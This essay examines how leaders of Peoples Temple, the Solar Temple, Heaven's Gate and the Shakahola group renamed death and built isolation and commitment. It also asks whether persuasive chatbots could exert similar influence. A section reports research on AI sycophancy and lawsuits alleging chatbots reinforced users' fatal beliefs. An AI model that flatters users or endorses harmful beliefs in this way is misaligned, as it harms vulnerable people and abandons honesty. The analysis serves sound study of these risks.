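# How leaders recast death in group suicides, and whether persuasive AI could do the same

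## The cases and the question

A few times in the last fifty years, members of a small, close community have died together, on a day or over a period their leaders had planned. Many of the dead had given the community years of work and most of their income, and many had explained beforehand, in letters, on tape or in farewell videos, why dying made sense to them. Scholars of religion have long asked what made death acceptable to these people. A newer question is whether a conversational AI, a program that will talk with one person for as long as that person likes, could supply any of the same influences.

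People already turn to such programs for company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship. Lawsuits now allege that chatbots played a part in users' deaths. This doesn't show that a chatbot could do what the leaders of these groups did, but it makes the comparison worth doing carefully, starting with what happened in the groups.

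### Four groups

Peoples Temple began in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially integrated church under Jim Jones and later moved to California. By the end of 1977, about a thousand people were living at Jonestown, its farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. In all, 918 people died on 18 November 1978. The *Peoples Temple Timeline*, an online reference entry, lists 909 deaths at Jonestown, five at a nearby airstrip (including the visiting US congressman Leo Ryan) and four in the capital, Georgetown.

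Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret founded the Order of the Solar Temple in Switzerland in the early 1980s as an esoteric group in the tradition of the medieval Knights Templar. Its members included a mayor, an orchestral conductor and a former Olympic skier. CDAMM's *Order of the Solar Temple*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, reports 53 deaths in October 1994 (48 in Switzerland and five in Quebec), 16 in France in December 1995 and five in Quebec in March 1997. Both founders died in 1994, so neither was there to order the 21 later deaths.

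Heaven's Gate grew out of a friendship between Marshall Applewhite, a music teacher, and Bonnie Nettles, a nurse. From the 1970s on, they taught that a spacecraft would carry prepared students to a higher level of existence. Nettles died of cancer in 1985. Thirty-nine people, including Applewhite, died in a rented house near San Diego in March 1997. According to the *Heaven's Gate Timeline*, their average age was 47 and most were well educated.

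In Kenya, the pastor Paul Mackenzie led followers into Shakahola forest, near the coastal town of Malindi, where police began to uncover bodies in April 2023. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights counts 448 bodies from the forest (The Straits Times, *Kenyan cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison*, 2026), and prosecutors link him to 52 more deaths at a second site. Kenyan courts have since convicted him of murder and manslaughter (Musambi, *Kenya cult leader found guilty of manslaughter of over 100 followers*, 2026).

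These groups are usually listed together, but they differ more than that suggests. Heaven's Gate faced no outside threat, and one member, Rio DiAngelo, left in the final week. At Jonestown armed guards stood by, and residents believed that enemies were about to invade and torture their children. At Shakahola, Mackenzie's accomplices beat people. Heaven's Gate therefore seems the best case for studying whether talk alone can bring anyone to accept death, and Shakahola the worst.

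### Terms

Group suicide usually means the planned deaths of several members of one group at about the same time. Heaven's Gate is the clearest example. The other three cases fit this definition less well because all included killings.

The Solar Temple's leaders called their deaths a "transit" to the star Sirius, and in their farewell letters they denied that this was suicide in any ordinary sense. They were reframing death, which means describing it as something else, such as a journey, a promotion, a protest or a reunion, so that choosing it no longer seems like choosing to die.

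Isolation means losing contact with people and information that could contradict the leader, the group or, in the newer case, the chatbot. Recruits to Heaven's Gate had to cut ties with the outside world and give up television and newspapers. About half of the early recruits found the life too austere and left, so the people who stayed no longer heard from those with doubts.

In escalating commitment, each sacrifice or public promise makes the next, larger one easier to ask for and harder to refuse. Some Peoples Temple members began by attending services, then handed over their pay in return for room and board, then moved to another continent. By February 1978, Jonestown residents were practising dying together in drills, according to CDAMM's *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*. A member who had given up a pension and flown to Guyana had far more to lose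 by refusing than one who had only heard a few sermons in San Francisco.

Coercion, unlike persuasion, gets compliance through force, confinement, threats or deception about what is happening. The judge in Mackenzie's murder trial found that people who tried to stop were beaten and tied up. A chatbot cannot physically restrain anyone, but it can produce false statements about what is happening, so coercion is still relevant to chatbots.

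### Two disputed labels

Newspapers were calling Jonestown a "mass suicide" within two days. The religious-studies scholar Rebecca Moore (2013), in *Rhetoric, Revolution, and Resistance in Jonestown, Guyana*, writes that the description was "never accurate", because some 300 infants and children could not choose to die in any meaningful sense. (Moore has a personal stake in the matter: her two sisters belonged to the community and had a part in the planning.)

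The adults' deaths are harder to classify. Odell Rhodes, who escaped that day, has always maintained that most of them died willingly, and on the tape of the final meeting only one person, Christine Miller, argues against the plan before the others shout her down. Josef Dieckman and other writers answer that the deaths were murder because residents could choose only between killing themselves and being killed. The lack of other audible objections is weak evidence of consent, because members informed on one another. But members had also said and written for months that they would die for their cause, and treating all of them as captives ignores what they told their own families. Rebecca Moore leaves the question open, but thinks the members saw themselves as martyrs for Black liberation.

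The label fits the Solar Temple no better. The Swiss magistrate André Piller sorted the deaths of 1994 into fifteen "true suicides", thirty people whom others had "helped" and seven whom the group had executed as traitors. These add up to 52, one short of the total. Police think most of those who died at one of the two Swiss sites expected to leave the earth by some supernatural means, not to die. "Group suicide" has the same flaw as "mass suicide", and its only real advantage is that readers know which events it refers to.

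Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) point out that scholars have never agreed on what "cult" means. Some people use it for a group with a controlling environment, others for one with a strange theology or a leader who lies. Rebecca Moore's essay *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (Erraticus, 2018) adds that calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has examined it. The terms "new religious movement" and "minority religion" can also mislead. The Hare Krishna movement was new in America in the 1960s but had a long tradition behind it in India, and a minority religion in one country can be the majority faith in another. Moore prefers to use a group's own name and, where the facts support it, to speak of "cult-like behavior".

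The two sides disagree partly because they meet different people. Psychologists and social workers see individuals whom a group has hurt, while sociologists and historians look at whole memberships. Defenders of the word "cult" also reply that "child abuse" is a vague term too, and nobody proposes to give it up. Thomas and Graham-Hyde themselves accept "cult" where it helps survivors describe and recover from what happened to them. The label matters little for a comparison with chatbots, because a chatbot isn't a religion and only particular practices might carry over, such as renaming death or cutting someone off from friends.

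### What a chatbot does, and where sycophancy comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The model answers each message by generating a continuation of the conversation so far, so the same question can get one answer at the start of a chat and another after five hundred messages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) account for this in the mathematics of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by allowing the input to be the whole dialogue, and they note that a user's position may emerge over many turns.

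Many assistants also draw on earlier sessions. The software adds a short profile of the user, or pieces of past chats, to the new question before the model answers. Assistants are also available at any hour. Jones sometimes talked late into the night over Jonestown's loudspeakers, but he was addressing a thousand people at once, while a chatbot responds to one person about that person's own life.

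Training can also make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies people are likely to prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, while keeping it close to the original model. If the people comparing replies favor agreement, this process can teach the chatbot to be sycophantic.

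Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes this worse. In the idealised version, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a user holds a false belief and the untrained model goes along with it 30% of the time. If agreeing replies all score one point higher than correcting ones, agreement rises to about 54% when β is 1 and about 76% when β is 2. If correcting replies score higher, agreement falls. If the untrained model almost never agrees, there is very little probability to multiply. Training therefore amplifies a bias already present in the scores. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such biases were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration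 tried.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), reports that people's preference for agreeable replies is smaller than usually claimed. The team graded replies in three public collections of human preferences. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result, and the margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was fine. In one collection, though, the margin reached 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The team didn't train any model on these preferences, so the finding doesn't refute Shapira and colleagues, whose calculation requires only a small gap and enough training pressure.

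Memory had a bigger effect. When the Meta team put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they did not want disagreement, against 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Someone sinking into a closed belief may need disagreement more than most users, but would probably get less of it. However, the users were synthetic, each test scored a single reply, and the 14 models did not include the newest ones of late 2026. The figures measure how sensitive models are to this kind of information, not how often real users meet the problem.

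### The evidence and its weak points

No single kind of evidence covers both the groups and the chatbots, and each kind has a main weakness:

- Leaders' letters, tapes and websites show how they renamed death, but they were addressing an audience, and their words cannot show who believed them.
- Timelines of the groups lean on survivors and former members, who put the sequence together already knowing how it ended.
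- Court and forensic findings are the best evidence of force, but trials decide guilt and not states of mind, and evidence gets lost, as when routine embalming destroyed much of it after Jonestown.
- Comparative sociology has only a handful of cases, and researchers mostly picked them because people died.
- Controlled experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but only over small stakes, since nobody could ethically test the real thing.
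- Lawsuits give one side's allegations, and clinical reports usually describe one patient or a few, with no comparison group.
- Chat logs preserve the actual exchanges, but the 391,562 messages that Moore and colleagues studied came from just 19 users, who had reported harm.
- Usage figures depend on what people admit in surveys and on how companies choose to count.
- Tests of chatbots are repeatable, but they often rely on simulated users, and their results age with every new model.

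## What leaders' own words show about how death was renamed

Peoples Temple first preached racial equality, the Solar Temple taught its members how to survive a catastrophe, and Heaven's Gate promised its students that they would never die. None of these groups began by asking anyone to die. Their leaders changed the meaning of death over several years, and enough tapes, letters and computer files survive to trace the changes. The Solar Temple's files are especially useful because its leaders did not mean to leave them. Drawing on his part in the Swiss police investigation, Mayer (1999) reports in *Our terrestrial journey is coming to an end* that Joseph Di Mambro wanted to leave only the farewell texts and videos he had prepared for the public. Police also recovered private recordings and drafts.

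### From risking death to choosing it

The phrase "revolutionary suicide" came from Huey Newton, who helped found the Black Panther Party in Oakland in 1966 to resist police violence against Black Americans. He contrasted it with "reactionary suicide", in which racism and poverty drive people to despair, drink, drugs and death. For Newton, revolutionary suicide meant fighting those conditions knowing that the fight would probably be fatal. Rebecca Moore points out that Newton's revolutionaries did not want to die. They accepted the danger because they had some chance of changing things.

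Many Temple members were already familiar with this language. Between 80 and 90 percent of the members in California were Black, and they had lived through a decade in which civil rights leaders and workers were murdered. When critics raised the alarm in 1978, the Temple's Harriet Tropp quoted Martin Luther King in reply, on the courage to die for a cause. Quoting King and Newton made Jones's idea sound old and respected, although neither man had proposed anything like it.

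*Salvation and Suicide* (Chidester, 2003) traces the change through Jones's sermons. In California, Jones talked about laying down his life for others, as a Christian martyr might, and about dying in battle against oppressors. He also said that anyone who came for one member would have to kill them all. At Jonestown he began to describe the members' bodies as weapons whose loss could embarrass the enemy, so dying no longer required a battle. Newton had treated death as something a person might suffer while trying to achieve something else, but for Jones it became the whole action, and it could achieve nothing beyond sending a message. He admitted that outsiders were likely to misread that message.

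The evidence does not fit this sequence neatly. The tapes are undated, so Chidester inferred their order from what Jones mentions in them. Jeannie Mills, a former member, recalled Jones proposing collective suicide to his inner circle as early as 1973, after eight people had defected. He apparently told them they would be "translated" to another planet and stay together for ever, then dropped the plan when someone objected that the public would think them insane. By Moore's account, Jonestown's residents did not discuss suicide openly until September 1977. The leaders may therefore have used the later meaning in private while most members still heard the earlier one.

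The two meanings of revolutionary suicide came into conflict at a community meeting on 16 February 1978. Edith Roller, a member who kept a journal, suggested sending the young people to Africa to serve in a revolutionary cause there. Others wanted to stay and fight off any attack. Both proposals were close to what Newton had meant. Jones rejected fighting because Black residents might have to kill Black soldiers, and the community would then lose its moral standing. He then announced that there was no alternative to revolutionary suicide, and a rehearsal followed.

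Jones called ordinary suicide selfish, hostile and vengeful, and warned that anyone who committed it would be reborn for 10,000 years. He taught that rebirth was a kind of imprisonment that only a revolutionary death could end. So the same act could trap or free a person, depending on what they called it and whom they did it for. A member who had always thought suicide was wrong could keep that belief and still agree to die.

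The members never agreed on what "revolutionary suicide" meant. On a tape from late summer 1978, some said they wanted their deaths to count for something, some wanted to show solidarity with freedom fighters elsewhere, and some were just tired of running. Liane Harris said that people in Jonestown had food and housing and that the children were learning. It was the only place she had found freedom, she said, and she would rather be dead than lose it. Her reason drew very little on Newton or on Jones's theory of protest. Newton disowned the Temple's use of his phrase.

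### A word that members could fill in for themselves

Di Mambro started talking about a "transit" in 1990 or 1991. It meant leaving voluntarily, perhaps to carry the seed of life to another planet, and members had to be ready at any time. He said he did not yet know how it would happen, but he sometimes compared it to passing through a mirror or mentioned a flying saucer. Neither image was new to his audience. At Luc Jouret's seminars in 1987, Mayer had seen a comic strip for sale about believers boarding a cosmic vessel. The group had also published two volumes on surviving the year 2000, which gave advice on storing provisions and giving first aid and contained no hint of suicide.

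Some former members later told the police they had taken the word to mean a move away from Geneva, and others a rescue from coming disasters. One had asked directly, two or three years before the deaths, and was told only that there was no need to worry and that everyone would leave together. Mayer reports these statements with caution, because witnesses in a murder inquiry have good reason to say they knew nothing. But the innocent readings are at least plausible, because they fit the group's survival manuals.

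When a leader uses a vague word like this, people can agree to something nobody has yet proposed. Suppose twelve people hear that the group will make a transit. Seven picture a move to Canada, four picture a rescue, and one suspects that it means dying. If the leader asks who is willing, all twelve can say yes. Each has then heard eleven friends agree, though at most one of the twelve has thought about what will happen. When the leader later settles the meaning, anyone who objects has to take back a promise in front of the others, which is much harder than refusing a plain proposal on the first day. Early talk of a transit would also have given a worried relative very little to report. Di Mambro may not have planned any of this, and in 1991 he may not have known what he was going to do.

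The meaning of "departure" narrowed first among the people closest to Di Mambro. The earliest known text explaining it dates from February 1993. Between December 1993 and January 1994, the core group received five messages in which a supposed "Lady of Heaven" named Jupiter as their next home and told them to put their affairs in order. On a private tape from spring 1994, Di Mambro and Jouret complain that the deaths in the 1993 siege of another religious community at Waco, Texas, came before their own. Di Mambro says that theirs will be "even more spectacular".

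Most members heard a different message. On 24 September 1994, six days before the first killings, about a hundred people met in Avignon to launch a successor organisation, and many went home feeling that something new was beginning.

Ambiguity cannot explain the 21 later deaths, however. After October 1994 every surviving member knew what "transit" had meant. Some were troubled by how the others had died, yet told police they would have gone if anyone had called them, and a few felt disappointed at having been left out. Within months a core of survivors had decided that the dead had sacrificed themselves to prepare the way. By then the word's remaining appeal lay in the people who had already gone. (The same kind of vocabulary has since turned up in a lawsuit, which alleges that a chatbot called a user's death "transference".)

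### How the body became unnecessary

Heaven's Gate had to change its doctrine more, because its first teaching ruled out suicide. Bonnie Nettles and Marshall Applewhite taught that disciplined students would turn their human bodies into eternal, genderless ones, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and that a spacecraft would then collect them. Balch and Taylor (2002) write in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* that the group believed people could enter the Kingdom of Heaven only in a living physical body. The group also called the Kingdom the Next Level and thought of it as a physical place.

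Students had seen the leaders revise a prophecy before. Nettles and Applewhite had predicted that enemies would kill them and that they would rise again after three and a half days. When this had not happened by 1976, they announced that hostile press coverage had been the killing. Applewhite later wrote that they had found this embarrassing and expected the students to call them charlatans, but almost all accepted it and asked what came next. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) quotes his account at length. Spacecraft also failed to arrive on several announced dates, and a former member who goes by Sawyer says in Time's *The Faithful Among Us* that both leaders became depressed about it.

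Nettles's death in 1985 was harder to explain. She was the senior of the two, and the group believed she was the heavenly Father of the Gospels, yet her body had not transformed. Applewhite now taught that the students' discipline was growing a second, parallel body with a different molecular structure. He also came to teach that Nettles was alive in the Next Level, which implied that a person could get there without their body.

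Nettles's death made the new doctrine possible but clearly not inevitable. Nine years passed after her death before Applewhite asked the students what they would think of having to kill their earthly bodies. That same year, 1994, the group gathered on a pier in Santa Monica to wait for a spacecraft that would take them alive. A poster from that August announced that shedding their bodies "may be required", according to Lalich (2004, *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*).

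The group's vocabulary eased the change. Members called the body a "vehicle". Under the old teaching, they needed it to reach the Next Level, even as they learned to despise its desires. Later they could leave it behind. One student compared it to an old used car. Because members could keep using the same word after the doctrine reversed, the change may not have felt like a reversal.

Applewhite then redefined suicide. Benjamin Zeller's history of the group, *Heaven's Gate: America's UFO Religion* (2014), quotes him as writing that the word's true meaning was to turn against the Next Level when it was being offered. Lalich quotes him saying in his farewell video that staying would be the suicide. *Only the ways of space*, McKee's review of Zeller's book, says that Applewhite deliberately avoided the word, but that can't be quite right, since he avoided only its ordinary sense. A student known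 as Glnody gave much the same definition as Applewhite in a farewell statement, so at least one follower had learned it well enough to repeat it.

Applewhite had taught that students could enter the Next Level only through a living representative, and that he was that representative. Wessinger compares this with Hindu traditions in which disciples also depend entirely on a guru. In those traditions the guru names a successor before dying, but Applewhite's teaching had no place for one. He was 65 and had severe heart disease, so his students could expect to lose their teacher and their salvation at about the same time. This gave them a reason to die with him that was separate from their beliefs about the comet.

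### Josephus and Masada

Leaders could find much of this in older writing. The first-century historian Josephus describes how Jewish rebels in the fortress of Masada chose to die together in about 73 CE, when a Roman army was about to break in. He gives their commander, Eleazar, a long speech in favour of it. In the part Chidester quotes, Eleazar presents defeat as freedom and death as a return, saying that death gives the soul its liberty and lets it go to its own pure home, beyond the reach of calamity.

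Historians doubt that Eleazar gave the speech Josephus attributes to him. Josephus was not there, and by his own account the only survivors were two women and five children who had hidden underground. They could hardly have remembered a long philosophical speech. Ancient historians commonly composed speeches to suit an occasion, and Eleazar's remarks on the soul and the body sound much more like Plato than like a rebel commander in the Judean desert. Josephus could evidently write either side of the argument, since he had earlier described himself trapped at Jotapata, telling companions who wanted to die rather than surrender that suicide was an offence against God. We can learn from the Masada speech what an educated writer of the time thought would sound convincing, but little about what convinced the people at Masada.

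### The recurring moves

Six moves recur across the three modern groups, though not equally in each.

| Move | Peoples Temple | Solar Temple | Heaven's Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new name | Revolutionary suicide | Transit, departure | Exit, evacuation |
| A destination | Mostly rest, and a place in history | Jupiter, Venus or Sirius | The Next Level, by spacecraft |
| A reunion | Only in the 1973 talk of another planet | "Elder Brothers" who had gone ahead | Nettles |
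| A denial that this is suicide | Ordinary suicide is selfish, this is protest | The group is going home | Staying behind is the real suicide |
| A deadline | An invasion that members believed was close | A call that could come at any hour | The Hale-Bopp comet |
| An insistence on free will | Votes and recorded pledges | Messages asking members to come freely | Leaders telling students to decide for themselves |

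Peoples Temple is the weakest fit. Jones told residents that death was a quiet rest and that he took little comfort from the idea of an afterlife. He promised no reunion and little in the way of a destination, so neither can be necessary. Jonestown instead had armed guards and a far more frightening deadline.

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) provides some experimental evidence that renaming an act affects moral judgment. The 1,906 Americans surveyed judged actions more favourably when an agreeable term replaced a disagreeable one, such as "enhanced interrogation" for torture. But rating a stranger's conduct in a survey is very different from deciding whether to die, and the study doesn't show that a new name could lead anyone to choose death.

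Heaven's Gate kept moving its deadlines. The *Heaven's Gate Timeline* records a "last call" in 1991 and 1992 and then a "final offer" in 1993. The later rumour of a spacecraft behind the comet was false, but anyone could see the comet itself, and astronomers could predict when it would be closest. This gave the last deadline, unlike the earlier ones, a date that Applewhite had not invented.

Of the leaders' claims about death, the claim that members chose it freely fits worst with their other statements. The third of the Solar Temple's five messages invites members to come without feeling any pressure, then threatens those who do not try hard enough to escape the Earth. On the tape from spring 1994, Di Mambro says that people who have changed their minds are still bound by their commitment. In Heaven's Gate, the leaders usually explained their own plans and told the students to make up their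 own minds. Lalich, who develops a broader theory of such decisions, calls this an "illusion of choice", because everyone knew which answer would let them stay. That may be too strong, since students could leave and several did, but it fits those who wanted to stay rather well.

Insisting on free will also changes who is blamed. The philosopher Suzanne Stern-Gillet, whom Moore discusses, argues that calling a death suicide holds the dead person responsible, while calling it martyrdom holds someone else responsible. The phrase "revolutionary suicide" did both, because it presented the members as having chosen freely and the United States as at fault, leaving Jones with no responsibility.

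The leaders also renamed the killing of other people. Di Mambro spoke of "justice and sentence" for traitors, which he explained as a kind of impersonal vengeance. At a Jonestown meeting in April 1978, residents said they would kill their children rather than leave them to fascists, and Jones called this compassion. Moore takes the parents' fear seriously and compares them with families at Masada and in the Second World War who killed their children to spare them something worse. She concludes that the Jonestown parents killed their children but did not murder them. That may be fair to parents who truly expected torture, but it does not excuse Jones, who had taught them to expect it.

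### Why most talk of passage is harmless

Describing death as a passage isn't enough to cause suicide, since billions of people have heard it described that way and gone on living. Moore cites the philosopher Margaret Battin, who observes that the mainline religions condemn suicide while promising reunion with the dead and the release of the soul. The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, compares the body to clothes that one takes off, which is close to what Heaven's Gate taught. Expecting flying saucers on a set date isn't enough to cause a group suicide either. Chen Tao, a group in Garland, Texas, expected God to arrive with flying saucers in 1998, and the episode ended peacefully when the prophecy failed.

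The imagery alone therefore explains very little. The main difference seems to be how the leaders used it. A funeral sermon about passage comforts the living after a death has happened. These leaders applied the same language to a plan for particular people to die at a particular time. Most religious communities also forbid suicide, which limits how anyone can act on the hope of heaven. Jones and Applewhite kept that rule but changed what it prohibited. Applewhite defined suicide as staying, so a student who believed suicide was wrong then had a moral reason to leave.

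Belief in a doomed world helped leaders recast death. Heaven's Gate taught that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that ordinary people were something like plants, without living souls. People who believe they have nothing left to stay for need less persuading that death leads somewhere better. The Solar Temple's leaders also concluded that the planet was dying, though Wessinger thinks they could as easily have gone on working for a new age if events had gone better for them. Jacques Breyer, one of the thinkers behind the group's ideas, had offered dates for the end ranging from 1995 to 2666, so the doctrine would have allowed a long wait.

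Wessinger also points to social support. India honours people who renounce family and possessions, and religious suicide there is rare and mostly involves elderly individuals. Americans laughed at Heaven's Gate, and its members took the ridicule they met online in 1995 as a signal to start preparing to go. The ridicule probably deepened their alienation, but the group had put up with it for twenty years by then, so it can't be the whole explanation.

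Some traditions have sanctioned chosen death. Chidester's closest parallel to Jonestown is the Old Believers, Russian Christians who rejected church reforms in the seventeenth century. By one estimate, about 20,000 of them had died in collective suicides by 1700, and they thought of these deaths as martyrdom. They had left the official church, which had excommunicated them, and soldiers really were coming. The moderates, who opposed the practice, eventually prevailed, perhaps, as Chidester notes, because they had survived.

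### What the words cannot tell us

These texts show what leaders said, but they are poor evidence of whether followers believed it. The Jonestown tapes are full of applause, but Chidester admits that it is very hard to look beyond Jones and learn about the people listening, some of whom fell asleep. Written pledges are no better as evidence. When residents had to write down what they would do in a final crisis, Thom Bogue promised to die fighting the enemy. He had tried to escape many times, and on the last day he left with Congressman Ryan and survived.

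It is also uncertain what the leaders believed. Di Mambro faked the apparitions of spiritual beings in his ceremonies, and his son exposed him. But Mayer thinks Di Mambro very likely remained convinced of his mission to the end.

Later conduct can be better evidence of sincere belief. Two Heaven's Gate believers who were not in the house during the group suicide of March 1997 killed themselves later, one that May and the other in February 1998, when Applewhite was no longer alive to persuade them. The second, Chuck Humphrey, had spent the intervening months giving interviews and sending the group's recordings to libraries. It is hard to see what he could have gained by pretending to believe.

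Belief also comes in degrees. In December 1993 a Swiss officer of the Solar Temple wrote to Di Mambro that the evidence of trickery was growing, and that he would be very upset to learn he had bowed down before an illusion. In the same letter he promised to keep working for the order as long as it needed him. He was about to leave the farm where he lived with other members when they killed him in October 1994.

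## How isolation and commitment grew over time

The Swiss officer doubted Di Mambro but stayed, and people in the other groups did much the same. What they had already given up or promised helps to explain why. Jonestown has the fullest record of how this built up. Moore (2009), in *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple*, draws on the journal of Edith Roller, a former college professor who wrote down what residents ate, who visited and what she was thinking during a rehearsal. Roller died at Jonestown, so she never revised her account. Survivors gave theirs after the deaths, and Moore thinks the deaths changed what they remembered. The tapes were also made without hindsight, as was the sworn statement that Deborah Layton, a defector, gave in mid-1978. This earlier evidence usually deserves more weight than later memories that conflict with it.

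### Jonestown before the votes

A small crew began clearing the land in April 1974, and one early settler remembered the place as almost a paradise. Only about 40 people lived there in April 1977, but almost 400 more arrived that month and another 500 by the end of the year. The first settlers had built fifty houses for four people each, and some soon held twenty.

Leaving required a tractor ride, then a boat or a small plane. The residents' passports were all kept in one trunk, and a censor checked letters home. The move also made the community depend on people who might have preferred to leave. Pensioners' social security payments brought in about $36,000 a month, and the settlement needed money to buy food.

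Jonestown still had plenty of visitors, including government ministers, dentists and a vet. The American consul interviewed 75 residents over three visits. But a visitor could talk to many residents and learn very little about what worried them, because Jones prepared people for these conversations. On one tape he pretends to be a reporter asking about the food, and tells a woman to mention meat before rice. Moore's parents visited in May 1978 and came away impressed by the energy of the place. She thinks the residents were partly putting on a show for them, although what her parents saw was not wholly false.

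### From a vote to a rehearsal

In September 1977 a lawyer arrived with court papers in a custody dispute over a child Jones claimed as his son. A Guyanese court then issued a warrant for Jones's arrest. For days, residents stood around the edge of the settlement with farm tools, expecting the army to attack. Tim Carter, who lived there and escaped on the last day, writes in the Jonestown Institute's *Murder or Suicide* that Jones staged some of these crises, including gunshots fired into the community during this siege.

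According to Carter, Jones asked the roughly 700 people present who wanted to commit revolutionary suicide, and two said yes. He asked again the next day, and a third joined them. Moore, who cites Carter, writes that three more joined on the second day, which would make five. On either count, fewer than one per cent agreed, and all of them were women in the leadership.

Jones then told Guyana's deputy prime minister by radio that all but two residents had voted to die rather than return to the United States. Moore thinks he was reporting the same result in reverse. Jones had also changed the question, since a person could prefer death to going back without wanting to die that week.

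The votes apparently persuaded almost nobody. But residents had now voted on their own deaths, and a leader can easily bring up a community's past vote. In the Jonestown Institute's *Q944 Transcript*, made from another tape, Jones warns residents against running away and reminds them that "we took that vote". It isn't certain which vote he meant.

The crisis of 16 February 1978 began when Guyana gave the settlement's doctor a temporary licence instead of a permanent one. Jones linked this to a friendly minister's fall from power. The meeting lasted from six in the morning until half past ten at night. After a debate over Africa and armed resistance, Jones had everyone line up for what he said would be their deaths. According to Roller, people could voice reservations, but those who did had to go first.

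That rule made silence the sensible choice whatever a person believed, because objecting meant dying sooner if the danger was real and failing in public if it was a test. Roller doubted that the danger was real and thought the crisis too minor to die over, but she stayed in line. She thought about her sisters and the poetry she would never read, and was annoyed that she didn't have her watch. When Jones announced that nobody was going to die, she was a little disappointed, because she would have to go back to the extra chores she was doing as a punishment. She wrote that very few people had protested, but her own thoughts show that a person could stay silent without agreeing.

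Members could object, but they risked being singled out. Weightman (1983), in *Making Sense of the Jonestown Suicides*, quotes Gerald Parks, who kept his hand down the first time he heard Jones ask for volunteers. Guards were watching, and Jones called him to the front to explain himself. Parks said he had not come to Guyana to kill himself and reminded Jones of his own teaching against suicide. He got the usual answer about dying for a cause.

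Parks remembers everybody else raising a hand, but Carter remembers two people in favour. They may be describing different meetings. Parks gave his interview after he had left with Congressman Ryan and lost his wife in the attack at the airstrip. Weightman warns that former members have a reason to describe a discredited group in terms outsiders will accept, and admits that she had to rely on intuition about whom to believe.

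### Promises made in public

In March 1978 Jonestown resident Pam Moton wrote to every member of the US Congress that the community would rather die than be harassed from one continent to the next. The Concerned Relatives, an organisation of former members and worried families, attached her letter to the human-rights complaint they published in April. Their press conference set off another crisis at Jonestown, which lasted on and off for two days. Moton had meant to make outsiders back away, but her letter alarmed them, and the pressure they applied in response made her position look more reasonable to residents. Moore thinks the relatives had no idea they were having this effect.

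At the April meeting, residents took turns describing what they would like to do to their relatives. Moore says that nobody took these threats seriously and that people made them to prove their loyalty. But a daughter who had just threatened her father in front of the whole community would probably have found it harder to write and ask him for a ticket home.

Residents also had to report one another's complaints. Layton later described an eleven-year-old boy who told the leaders that his father had worked out a way to leave. They put the father on a punishment crew and moved the boy to better quarters. Her own defection in May made the leaders more suspicious, since she had handled much of the Temple's money.

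In the Jonestown Institute's *Q245 Transcript*, the late-summer tape on which residents gave their differing reasons for dying, one speaker says "we've come to a decision", which also commits people who have said nothing. In October, residents stood up one after another and said they were willing to die that night. One of them was Shanda James, who was 19. Vernon Gosney, another resident, later said he had seen her under heavy sedation, which the leadership used on people who were mentally ill or desperate to leave. It isn't clear whether the sedation came before or after her pledge.

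### How seriously people took the drills

Residents called the worst emergencies White Nights. According to the Jonestown Institute's *What are White Nights?*, former members can defend any count from two or three, which includes only the armed sieges, to almost a hundred, which includes every meeting at which Jones mentioned death. Moore counts about six occasions on which people believed they were in mortal danger and prepared to die.

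Full rehearsals may have been even rarer. In her sworn statement, Layton described only one during her five months at the settlement. Moore dated it to January 1978 in her book, but wrote in a later article that it may have been the one Roller described in February. So the whole community may have rehearsed only once or twice by the time Layton left, although it talked about death far more often. Rehearsals had begun earlier in the inner circle. Former members say that at a meeting in San Francisco, probably in 1976, Jones told his closest aides that they were about to die, watched their reactions, and then said it had been a test.

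Some survivors insist that residents never took the drills seriously. This is quite plausible, since Roller had doubts while in the queue. The Jonestown Institute's *What exactly happened on 18 November 1978?* describes the drills as a test of loyalty, and people can pass such a test without meaning what they say.

Moore believes that without the rehearsals the last act would have been unthinkable. She may be right, but the drills could have mattered even if they never made anyone willing to die. People who had lined up before and gone to bed unharmed had learned that lining up was safe and arguing was dangerous. On the last day, that lesson could have kept some of them in the queue until others began to die. If so, the drills affected sceptics too, and private disbelief protected residents less than the survivors' argument implies.

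About 300 full-time members were away from Jonestown on 18 November, and Carter reports for the Jonestown Institute that only two of them killed themselves. He concludes that few members had ever accepted the plan. The comparison is imperfect, because the absent members faced no guards and heard no speech from Jones, and many had not been through the drills. But they belonged to the same movement. The Temple's basketball team, which was in the capital for a match, had already refused Jones's order to come back. Belief in the cause was not enough to bring about these deaths without the setting Jones had built at Jonestown.

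### Christine Miller's objections

By the time the final meeting began, many of the people most ready to leave had already gone. Fourteen left with Ryan, and another eleven escaped through the jungle, most of them after saying they were going on a picnic. Some who wanted to go stayed because their husband or wife refused to leave.

Howard, Whicker and colleagues transcribed the tape of that meeting in *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*. Jones asks for dissenting opinions, and Christine Miller asks whether it is too late to go to Russia. The question was reasonable, because the leaders had been planning a move to the Soviet Union and everyone had been learning Russian. She then says that too few people have left, some twenty, to justify everyone else dying. She argues that the babies deserve to live and that if the community destroys itself, its enemies will have won. When these arguments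 fail, she says that each person has a right to choose.

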